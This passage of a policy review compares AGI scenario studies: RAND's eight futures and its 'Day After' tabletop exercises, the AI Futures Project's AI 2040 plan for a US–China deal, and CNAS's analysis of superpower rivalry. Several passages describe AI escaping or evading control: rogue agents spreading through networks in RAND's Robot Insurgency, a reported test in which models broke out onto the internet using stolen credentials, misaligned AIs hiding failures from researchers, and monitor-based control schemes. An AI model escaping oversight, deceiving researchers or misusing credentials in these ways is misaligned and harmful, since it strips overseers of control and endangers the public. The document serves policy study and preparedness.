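The method has five steps. Planners first identify the important assumptions in an existing plan, then work out which could fail within the period it covers. For each vulnerable assumption, they define signposts, shaping actions that usually aim to keep it true, and hedging actions that prepare for its failure. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, gives the example of someone who plans to drive to a restaurant in an unreliable car. Taking the car to a mechanic is a shaping action, while asking to borrow a neighbour's car if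 it breaks down is a hedging action.

Dewar and colleagues recommend using scenarios in the last step. The organisation imagines a world in which one of its assumptions has already failed, in enough detail to make the failure vivid, and asks what it should have done beforehand. Such a scenario is automatically relevant because it starts from something the organisation is counting on.

Pavel and colleagues use this method almost in reverse. They begin with eight futures, rather than a plan to test, and work back to what each would require. They say they also used the method to look for signposts, but they don't list any for individual futures. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues come closer to what Dewar intended in a later RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). They suggest that planners should revise any assumption of a long wait for AGI once AI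 can independently complete software projects that last several weeks, or once it automates more than half of AI research.

The eight futures do not include a plan, but they are much more informative when a reader uses them to test one than when they are read as stories. One candidate is the policy of keeping a technical lead over China and restricting its access to chips. The discussion of "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" contains most of what is needed to test it. The policy assumes that a technical lead brings geopolitical power, though a country following closely behind might get most of the same benefits. It also assumes that allies will keep cooperating on export controls and that AGI will earn enough money for private companies to keep funding it. If it does not, the government would have to invest far more.

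### The interviews, and the limits RAND admits

Pavel and colleagues interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers, for about an hour each. They showed the interviewees draft futures and asked which were most likely and which were preferable, but they do not report how many people chose each one. They write that there were four drafts, although their interview script lists five.

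The five draft scenarios were organised around whether humans could govern AGI. In two of them, governance succeeds, and humans either keep AGI in check and enjoy a "New Renaissance" of scientific discovery or decide that it is too dangerous and stop. In the other three, governance fails, and power goes to the AGI itself, to one country or alliance, or to non-state groups in a world of weakened governments. Interviewees repeatedly said the number of developers was a decisive factor, and they disliked treating the outcome as a simple American win or loss. RAND's revised grid accommodates both points, but it makes whether humans can govern AGI one consideration among several.

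Nearly all the interviewees ranked China second in AI, behind the United States. They disagreed about international control. Some favoured a single multilateral laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, while others wanted the United States to stay ahead permanently with a few trusted partners. Almost all worried that society would not withstand the disruption from AGI, even if the technology did what its developers intended.

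RAND admits that the eight futures are not a complete set, that their assumptions may turn out to be false, and that they may omit anything the interviewees overlooked. Pavel and colleagues also warn that the futures may give too much weight to technical matters because the interviewees were mainly AI experts. But most of the finished set is about relations between states, probably because the people who built the grid work on national security.

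Sarma and colleagues chose the eight futures for their impact rather than their probability, so a government that cannot prepare for all eight gets no help in deciding which to put first. They defend this approach by comparing AGI to a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without agreeing on its probability. They add that a government can know that an event has a 20 per cent chance and still know little about whether a given policy would change that chance. This is true, but a government also has to divide its money between threats, which requires at least a rough idea of how likely each one is.

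### The eight futures on the five questions

RAND assumes that AGI is possible and will transform the world, but gives no arrival date. Pavel and colleagues mention only a survey in which AI researchers put a 50 per cent chance on machines being able to do all human tasks by 2047.

Pavel and colleagues warn that a rapid takeoff would leave governments little time to adapt, but only one of their eight scenarios, The AGI Coup, depends on AI systems speeding up AI research. Adoption matters more in several of the others. In Authoritarian Advantage, China pulls ahead without needing a research breakthrough, because it is better at using AGI throughout its economy and society.

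States are the main actors in most of the futures, and the main threat is usually a rival state. The Wild Frontier is an exception because its threats include companies and criminals. The AGI Coup is another because it is the only future in which AI systems hold power for themselves, while in the others AI may malfunction but remains a tool.

Pavel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the difficulty of alignment underlies all eight scenarios, though they don't always apply this within the scenarios themselves. Authoritarian Advantage, for example, depends partly on AGI solving an old problem of dictatorship, that subordinates tell the ruler what he wants to hear. The AGI can solve it because it is "inherently loyal and presumably truthful", but Pavel and colleagues don't explain how China made it so. If it were neither loyal nor truthful, this scenario could easily turn into The AGI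 Coup.

By the grid's logic, an ending is good if the United States gains power. Pavel and colleagues do not rank the eight futures, but they describe "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" as what many policymakers and technologists hope for. They treat citizens' well-being as a secondary variable, to discuss where it seems important. The draft scenario in which humanity as a whole keeps AGI in check and benefits from it has no direct counterpart in the final set.

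## RAND's crisis exercises: a rogue AI and a Chinese AGI programme

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises put people in the middle of a crisis and have them consider what the US government should do about it that week, whereas the eight futures describe how the world might look once AGI has changed it. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that the effects of AGI could be so large, and their form is so uncertain, that officials will probably make most of their policy in response to particular incidents rather than in advance. RAND therefore wants them to rehearse some of those incidents beforehand.

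### How a Day After exercise works

Ten to 16 players meet for two hours. They don't have to prepare, so the exercise is easier to repeat with busy people. In both Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots, the players advise the president as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of cabinet-level officials. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players represent the interests of their assigned post but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

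The exercise has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about a crisis. The players ask questions, discuss what the United States should aim for and choose among courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared. In the second turn, the expert brings more news, usually bad, and the players debate again. The facilitator then asks what they now think of their earlier advice. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to what the government could have done to prevent it.

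The exercises are normally set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world with today's politics and weaknesses unless the scenario specifies a change. Players therefore have little to learn before they start, but this rule excludes much of what AI 2027 describes, where a year of AI progress transforms the government's position. RAND set Robot Insurgency even closer to the present. People who played it from spring 2025 faced an attack in late 2025 or early 2026.

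RAND writes both turns beforehand, and the exercise stops before anyone learns whether the players' final recommendations would have worked. The AI Futures Project's war game usually continues until someone builds superintelligence. RAND's notetakers record which questions the players' advice depended on, what abilities the players wished the government had, and which plans, or "playbooks", they wished somebody had already written.

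Rich Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, says their goal is "not prediction but preparedness". He counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by autumn 2025, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours.

### Robot Insurgency

Four groups played Robot Insurgency over two months. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible.

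One week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents, programs that can act without human direction, carried out the attack. No human controls them. They have spread through digital systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown. Smith and colleagues concede that it is unclear how humans would lose control of AI, but they chose the subject because the harm could be so great. In their summary of the scenario, they do not explain who built the agents or how the agents escaped human control, while *AI 2027* devotes most of its plot to those questions.

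All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. Officials would need to know which systems were in use and get cooperation from the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, but two groups raised concerns about how these would affect security and civil rights.

In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks the government would need to organise its response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared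 that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by this stage.

At least some players in every group also wanted to keep developing AI, even though they had just heard that AI systems had escaped human control. They argued that only AI-enabled defences could cope with AI-enabled attacks, and asked for a plan to keep research going during the crisis.

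### Why everything depended on who did it

The players' advice in the first turn depended mainly on whom they blamed for the attack.

| Culprit | What players wanted to do | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
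| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the AI spreads further | Essential partner |

They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing to cooperate closely against a rogue AI in the world's networks.

A wrong guess about the attacker would be hard to reverse. If the United States mobilised against China when the culprit was an AI, it would alarm the country whose help it most needed while the agents kept spreading. It would expose its defences to the attacker if it opened its networks to joint work with China and China had launched the attack. A more capable AI might create this confusion deliberately, as the American and Chinese AIs do in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

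Fear of further attacks made the problem worse. Players said that uncertainty about what was coming next would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action, the kind that does the most damage if they have blamed the wrong party.

Players in every group wanted the government to invest in faster attribution. They also wanted to know whether an AI agent had attacked by accident or on someone's instructions. Finding that out would require people who can analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, and the players noted that most such people work for private companies.

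They also looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised, strengthening the defences of military communications and preparing to disable dangerous robots. These steps would gain time but would not settle how the president should treat China.

All four groups raised a more promising idea, which was to set up a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI before any crisis. If the two governments were already used to discussing the problem, each could tell the other what was happening on its own networks. That would help with both attribution and the response, provided that each side believed the other.

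### Two Moonshots

China, only a suspect in Robot Insurgency, is a competitor in Two Moonshots, which Predd and colleagues ran six times. At the start of the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI, and asks for direct government support.

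The players had to judge whether China's deadline was realistic and whether the company was right about its own system, with no reliable way to check either. They wanted the government to develop the expertise to answer such questions about both American and foreign companies. The company's announcement now has a partial counterpart in what OpenAI's president said about GPT-6 Astra.

Players also discussed what was holding American companies back. They often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they considered giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

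The sharpest disagreement was about China. Players who gave less weight to threats to humanity than to the threat of falling behind wanted to hinder China's programme or speed up America's. Players who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China, for the sake of longer-term human security. Players' beliefs about first-mover advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but make a military crisis with China more likely or harder to contain.

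Players who worried more about safety predictably preferred safer policies, and Predd and colleagues' summary gives no figures for how many took each side. The players split in Two Moonshots, where the danger from AI is still a matter of opinion, but every group in Robot Insurgency considered cooperation with China vital once the briefing had confirmed that a rogue AI was loose. This suggests that much of the disagreement is about how likely the danger is, and that the same officials might quickly change their advice after a serious incident. This is only a guess, because the two scenarios also differ in other ways.

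Neither exercise focuses on the most dangerous option available to the United States, which is intervening to stop China from developing AGI. In August 2026, CNAS (2026) recommended a separate scenario exercise to test when and how the country might do this. That exercise would examine the American side of Mushroom Cloud Computing, the RAND future in which China turns to military threats because it is falling behind.

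### Viruses, criminals and lost jobs

RAND's 2026 reports on the Day After exercises focus less on China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether the government should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their answers depended partly on whether they thought AI had made biological weapons somewhat easier to develop or had changed the problem altogether. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

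In Europe, RAND worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, to run three exercises for senior German, Dutch and French officials. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that 15 to 20 officials in each country played cabinet ministers. In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government has funded and publicly promoted the model's developer, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake and harming a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and that anyone can download, so any influence the ministers had over the first developer is now of little use.

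The European players also faced the attribution problem. They had not agreed beforehand when a wave of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They relied on the developer's assessment of its own model, which might have been biased. They also had to choose whether to warn only a small circle of trusted allies or a wider group that might include adversaries.

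The largest set of exercises is about the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. The report concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. Mass unemployment is the crisis in these games, whereas in Authoritarian Advantage, one of the eight futures, it appears mainly as a weakness that helps China.

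### What the games can and cannot show

Girven calls the exercises "a growing empirical base" on how people reason about AGI policy. The description is fair for the range of arguments people make, but the exercises are much weaker evidence of what a government would do. Four runs of Robot Insurgency and six of Two Moonshots are too few to support conclusions about officials in general.

RAND also chose the players, inviting people whose government jobs involved AI or national security, people who had shown an interest in AI, and others whom its experts and earlier invitees recommended. Of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied widely between groups. Nine of the 12 players in the third group were junior analysts, while the fourth consisted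 entirely of current and former officials.

Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. This is reasonable for an exercise meant to collect ideas, but if two groups gave different advice, nobody can tell whether the changes, the players or chance caused the difference.

The design also partly determines some of the findings. If a briefing describes a government struggling to identify an attacker, players will probably ask for better ways to identify attackers. Their failure to find a single policy towards China that suited all the suspects is a more interesting result. Smith and colleagues propose that future runs give players the ability to attribute the attack quickly, or better-protected infrastructure, to see how much it helps, which would be closer to an experiment.

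Repeating RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise cannot show that a rogue AI attack is likely, because the players have to accept that it has happened. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes one relevant incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a test of their hacking abilities had found a way onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a popular website for AI developers. They had used stolen credentials and previously unknown security flaws. This makes RAND's premise less far-fetched, but the models were still trying to complete their test, whereas RAND's agents have no known goal and spread across the world.

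AI companies have started to hold similar rehearsals. The Axios article *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reported that they were preparing for the "day after" a disaster and a public revolt against AI. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) objects that debates about cybersecurity have followed the same pattern for thirty years. The scenario treats catastrophe as inevitable and assumes that the public will panic, and news media then take the fact that serious people are rehearsing it as evidence that the threat is real. Lawson criticises the companies and the press coverage, but RAND's exercises could be misused in the same way. A headline about officials struggling to contain a rogue AI would describe the exercise accurately but could still mislead readers about the risk.

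### The exercises on the five questions

RAND sets each crisis in the near future because AI is improving quickly, but the dates are not forecasts. The 12-month deadline in Two Moonshots is a Chinese target that the players are free to doubt. Robot Insurgency goes from an unexplained attack to a worldwide emergency in a week, but the exercises do not cover how AI might transform research or the economy over a longer period.

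The main threat varies with the scenario and, in Robot Insurgency, from one turn to the next. That scenario gives AI systems more independence than any of the eight futures except The AGI Coup. But its agents are silent, so players cannot negotiate with them or be deceived by what they say. Agent-4 is dangerous largely because people trust it, whereas players facing RAND's agents never have to decide whether to trust them.

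No run reaches an ending, good or bad. The players' requests suggest they would count it as success if the government could find out what was happening and still had time to act. Two Moonshots also required players to choose between an American lead and a safer relationship with China, and they disagreed.

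## AI 2040, a plan for a US–China deal to delay superintelligence

On 9 July 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. They recommend this scenario, unlike either ending of *AI 2027*. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Ajeya Cotra, another AI-safety researcher, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* that Plan A is basically an arms-control deal, an old idea that the team has tried to work out in detail.

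*AI 2040* recommends Plan A and tries to predict how things would go if governments adopted it, but it does not predict that they will. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from late July, Kokotajlo said he and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not an author this time, explains in *Introducing Plan A*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the scenario has America make only good choices. Other countries behave as they plausibly would, which includes trying to thwart America when that benefits them.

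The AI Futures Project calls this exercise "scenario scrutiny". It thinks most AI policy proposals don't hold up when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. Unlike RAND's eight futures, *AI 2040* proposes a plan, and it tests that plan with a year-by-year story and more than a dozen supplements, though the same people wrote the plan and ran the test.

### The 2028 election and the 2029 agreement

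In the scenario, AI agents do more work in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 but still need people to manage them, and no company has fully automated even its coding. Kokotajlo thinks real progress will probably be a bit faster. In the scenario, AI companies also grow richer, AI's effects on jobs become visible, and AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 presidential election. *AI 2040* also lists modest steps the government could take in 2027, such as funding the development of monitoring hardware and hiring people who can evaluate AI models.

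The new president concludes that the government cannot control the situation while the race continues, and proposes joint regulation to China. Beijing agrees in 2029 because it shares some of Washington's fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Kokotajlo concedes that real governments are somewhat unlikely to sign such a deal. In the scenario, most major countries join what becomes the Consortium over the next year or two. Each country still regulates its own companies but can see what the others' companies are doing.

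Governments have a much larger part in *AI 2040* than in *AI 2027*, where they mostly reacted to OpenBrain. The team has run about 100 war games, and in quite a few of them the United States and China agree to shut AI down, but usually too late, after a superintelligent AI has gone rogue. Under Plan A, they reach that agreement earlier, while it could still work.

### What the deal limits, and how each side checks

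*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a deal that begins with a temporary pause in research on AI capabilities. The deal then allows AI to improve, but not through a rapid intelligence explosion. Both countries set the same ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it at the same time.

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat, as they do in RAND's Corked Bottle. *AI 2040* tries to prevent cheating by tracking chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow every new one. Most existing chips are in data centres that are too big and use too much electricity to hide, and inspectors can trace many of the rest through sales records. According to Alexander, the two governments can find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that the other side may inspect.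 Engineers would need another year or two to finish the monitoring technology. The first equipment would cost a few billion dollars, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

Companies must also publish logs of everything they do in the data centres where they train AI, including their designs and training methods. The AI Futures Project calls this total research transparency. Data centres that serve customers stay private. Companies also keep their model weights secret, so that terrorists cannot remove a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Kokotajlo prefers published logs to monthly visits by government auditors, because a company could misbehave between visits or mislead an auditor who does not understand the work. Rival companies reading the logs have the expertise and the motive to spot a problem quickly.

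Publication also gives away America's lead in algorithms, which Kokotajlo calls a serious concession to China. In return, the United States locks in a lead in computing power. He is open to different terms if Americans find these too generous.

The remaining 1.5 per cent of chips could still supply a secret project. In a side branch of the scenario, the Chinese Communist Party builds one beneath a hydroelectric power station, using smuggled chips equivalent to about 500,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with a world total equivalent to about 200 million at the start of 2029. The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10 per cent chance that such a project would both stay hidden and advance fast enough to win. This estimate is rough, since *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

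### Mutually assured compute destruction

The deal lets the world's computing power keep growing, so if the deal later breaks down, a new race to superintelligence would go much faster than the old one. AI 2040 therefore proposes making data centres built after 2029 easy for the rival power to destroy. If the deal fails, both countries return to roughly the computing power they had before it.

One method is to build chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. The other is to put new data centres where the rival can seize them. The United States would build in Mongolia and China in Canada, although Kokotajlo would accept any willing hosts. He expects staff to destroy their own chips rather than let an enemy take them, which would be less likely to start a world war than a missile strike on Virginia.

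Pressing this button is supposed to be extremely expensive. Kokotajlo wants governments to be able to stop a rival that is about to build superintelligence alone, but he doesn't want them to threaten each other's data centres over tariffs. They would have to handle less serious disputes through ordinary diplomacy.

### The 2030s at the level of top experts

In the scenario, the deal delays AI that matches top human experts in nearly every profession, so companies build it in the mid-2030s instead of by 2030. Kokotajlo calls such systems "top-expert-dominating AIs" and suggests thinking of them as people who work faster and cost less. Their number grows as fast as factories can make chips and robots, so it doubles once or twice a year.

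This makes change during the slowdown very fast by any other standard. Economic growth reaches about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33. Governments then become nervous about the pace and limit growth to about one doubling a year by capping computing power and robots, with permits that companies can trade. They also confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all sides can monitor. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project estimates that the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s.

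By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs. The government distributes the permit revenue as a citizens' dividend. According to Alexander, the dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for very large falls in prices. It rises much faster than the whole economy, and this depends on tying it to the production of computing power.

Kokotajlo is fairly confident that people would enjoy the wealth but expects them to find the social changes "bewildering and scary". One such change in the scenario is the invention of reliable lie detectors in the mid-2030s. Voters press politicians to take the tests, and democracy benefits. *AI 2040* acknowledges that powerful people could instead use the detectors to find and purge whistleblowers. Reliable lie detection would also make cheating on the deal harder, but *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the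 scenario, points out that AI could do little to help with enforcement in the deal's first years.

### The pause, and superintelligence in 2040

Once AI systems match top experts, the Consortium stops increasing their capabilities. It spends the following years using these systems to work out how to make more capable ones safe.

At first, nobody has to trust these AIs. Other AIs, trained by different companies, monitor everything they do. Testing teams try to get past the monitors, which are improved whenever they fail. Researchers also clean up training data, study the AIs' internal workings and keep them reasoning in readable English, even where "neuralese" would be more efficient. Kokotajlo expects a few years of this work to produce AIs that are honest in normal circumstances, though nobody could prove that they would stay honest in every situation. Huge numbers of these AIs would then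 work on that harder problem, perhaps at 100 times human speed, and might replace neural networks with something that people can prove things about.

OpenBrain needed only about six months for this in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo now argues that a few months is probably not enough, because researchers may have to stop and start again several times, and a clever misaligned AI can hide the failures they need to see. Even ten years would probably be too little time for humans working alone.

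Kokotajlo has discussed the plan with people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI-safety group. As he describes their view, regulators would go wrong earlier, by approving an AI that only seems aligned, so the honest workforce would never exist. His own biggest worry is also that regulators will make bad decisions. He replies that Plan A gives them more time and information than any other way of building superintelligence, and that anyone who still expects them to fail should prefer not to build it. He puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 per cent, and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

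If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue. In the scenario, alignment is solved by about 2040, and governments give aligned AIs final authority over things like nuclear weapons while humans keep making policy. An intelligence explosion soon follows. Alexander says the team chose that timing partly to keep the story moving, and that people should let the AIs take until 2100 if they wanted that long to be sure.

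### The four plans the authors rank lower

*AI 2040* gives the president four alternatives to Plan A, each with a short scenario of its own.

| Plan | What the United States does | Why the authors rank it below Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| B | Slows down somewhat and sabotages Chinese AI to protect its lead | Risks a conflict with China and still leaves a race |
| C | Adds safety rules, but only as many as its lead over China allows | Buys a few months, which is probably too little |
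| D | Lets companies race through the intelligence explosion | Makes loss of control and extreme concentration of power likely |
| S | Joins an international ban on new AI models, while existing ones stay in use | The ban may collapse, or a secret project may outlast it |

In the short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, the United States negotiates with China, but the talks fail because it will not let China verify American compliance. Verification is therefore the difference between those plans and Plan A.

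Plan S is harder to rank against Plan A. The AI Futures Project told a critic at the launch that Plan S might even be better. The main objection is that arms-control deals do not last. Alexander points to New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. If a ban collapsed after ten years without progress on safety, the race would resume. How people use the delay may therefore matter more than how long it lasts, as *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also argues.

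A new president could abandon Plan A just as easily. The comparison is also uneven, since Plan A has a long scenario and its rivals have only sketches. Larsen, the first-named author, seems aware of this and called for equally detailed competing plans the day after publication, in a post on further work titled *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026).

### If the deal collapses

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with firewood. Under the plan, software progress slows from about 2030, but computing power grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so the explosion would be 25 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033 and about 600 times faster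 if it collapsed in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The deal then depends on the threat to destroy data centres, and Davidson doubts that governments would carry it out. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation. Under this deal, the country that complies has to attack first, and retaliation would destroy its own data centres. It would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, because otherwise the cheater could quickly rebuild. Deliberating for a few days could be fatal. Davidson's possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without asking a human.

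Kokotajlo concedes that governments might be afraid to enforce the deal. He imagines an American company with a fairly good safety case going ahead while other countries hope for the best. He thinks this would still be much better than the present course, because the world would have had several extra years to study alignment, and other governments would hold back only if they thought the danger was modest. The second reason is weak because, as Davidson argues, governments might hold back even if they thought the danger was large, since enforcement would ruin them. Kokotajlo also argues that the deal becomes more stable each year because both sides have more to lose from its collapse, but those growing losses also make it harder to punish a cheater.

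Davidson would reverse the order, first banning new data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but objects that nobody can uninvent an algorithm and that new kinds of AI are more likely than larger versions of familiar ones to break existing safety methods. He also argues that plentiful computing power would let developers use safe but inefficient designs. Davidson accepts much of this but thinks his order keeps more options open, because governments could add data centres later far more easily than remove them.

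He also worries about who would win a renewed race. Under Plan A, the United States' share of the world's computing power falls from 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent in 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 per cent. Destroying the new data centres would restore the old ratio, but China would keep the published algorithms. Kokotajlo is willing to renegotiate the terms, which could reduce this problem but would probably make the deal less attractive to Beijing.

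### If research feedback stalls, or ideas matter more than chips

A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten wished the plan had covered more fully a world in which AI's ability to improve AI stalls or slows. In that world, the delay might hold back useful technology for little benefit. Alexander had partly conceded this in his post, writing that if AI produces only a few handy inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters. Kokotajlo's closest reply is that an intelligence explosion held back by a shortage of computing power would be relatively easy to regulate. That would make the deal easier to enforce, but it doesn't show that the deal would be needed.

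Davidson's argument makes the problem worse. If a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, Plan A would remove that shortage and could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain without a deal can accept that risk, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent has much more to lose.

In the AI Futures Project's launch discussion, another critic feared that researchers would find an algorithm so efficient that controlling big data centres no longer helped, and that publishing all research would spread it. He wanted legal limits on sharing such work. The team replied that Plan A is already meant to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. The team is open to stricter limits if there is enough political support.

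The objection that most influenced Kokotajlo came from Richard Ngo, another former OpenAI researcher, who argued that domestic issues might drive AI policy more than rivalry with China. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and approach China afterwards. One rule he suggests would require them to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and training. This might slow their progress by a quarter to a half, but China would gain only a little, because much of its progress comes from copying American work.

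### AI 2040 on the five questions

AGI, as defined here, arrives in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top experts in nearly every profession, and superintelligence follows in 2040. Both dates result from the policy. Without a deal, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

In *AI 2040*, governments hold back AI research while AI spreads through the economy very quickly, whereas in *AI 2027* research moves faster than adoption. Kokotajlo would like AI companies to automate jobs in the rest of the economy before they automate their own.

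AI 2040 ranks loss of control as the most worrying danger, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, job losses, and misuse by terrorists or criminals. It treats China mainly as a partner that might cheat.

In this scenario, governments make the important decisions until about 2040. AI systems do most of the world's work but remain under guard, and the plan includes offering deals to any that turn out to be misaligned. *Plan A by AI 2040* asks why anyone should expect the AIs of 2035 to honor such deals.

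In AI 2040, a good ending is one where humans can trust the AIs they have built and dozens of companies in many countries share the technology. It does not include an American victory over China.

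## CNAS on how AGI could change US–China rivalry

*AI 2040* depicts the United States and China agreeing to slow down. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published seven weeks later, on 27 August 2026, assumes that they remain rivals and examines how AGI would change the balance of power between them. Its author, Jacob Stokes, was a national-security official in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific Security Program. His paper is an analysis, without characters or a plot, but it follows the rivalry through four phases, from neither country having AGI to both having it.

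### Assuming AGI without predicting it

Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether or when it will arrive. He then offers "informed speculation" based on the history of US–China competition and international relations scholarship. This lets people who disagree about when AGI will arrive discuss the same consequences. It is also consistent with a commentary CNAS had published the previous December, which urged humility on the grounds that nobody knows whether AGI is possible (CNAS, 2025).

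Stokes defines AGI more loosely than this report does. In his definition, AGI performs at human level on "a wide variety of tasks", but not necessarily on every intellectual task a human can do. A system could therefore count as AGI and still perform poorly on a task that matters greatly to a government.

He examines whether China is trying to build AGI by reading its policy in four ways, and concludes that the truth is a messy mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it doesn't guide China's AI researchers as it guides Silicon Valley, and perhaps it never will. Other specialists lean more to one side. In *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want a powerful general-purpose technology, not AGI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds that view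 increasingly hard to defend. In 2017 the Chinese term for AGI could mean general-purpose AI, but the new Five-Year Plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models. This is good evidence that officials now have AGI in mind, though it is little guide to how much they will spend on it.

### Turning AGI into power

Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a state still has to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence. The AGI must be able to carry out specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. Sometimes this conversion may fail entirely. If an AGI designs an excellent warship, for example, the navy still needs shipyards, steel and crews, and the design adds nothing to the country's power if a swarm of ordinary drones can do the same job for less.

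Stokes describes five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, control of information, military capability, misalignment or loss of control, and political effects. A country must convert AGI into power, which limits what it can gain from each.

Growth depends heavily on what kind of AI a country has. Researchers at RAND model two extremes. In Tool World, AI only assists people, so its benefits depend on how many people it can assist. In Agent World, AI agents do tasks at least as well as humans and can copy themselves, so a country could expand its workforce about as fast as it could build and power computers.

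If people around the world came to rely on one country's AI for answers, that country might also gain influence over what they read and believe. But the most widely used AI may not be the best one. In CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's work on China, Vivek Chilukuri notes that Chinese models with downloadable weights are becoming popular worldwide as free, adaptable alternatives to closed American models. A government with the only AGI would have strong security reasons to keep it at home, as the United States does in RAND's New '90s, so a weaker model that anyone can download might spread much further.

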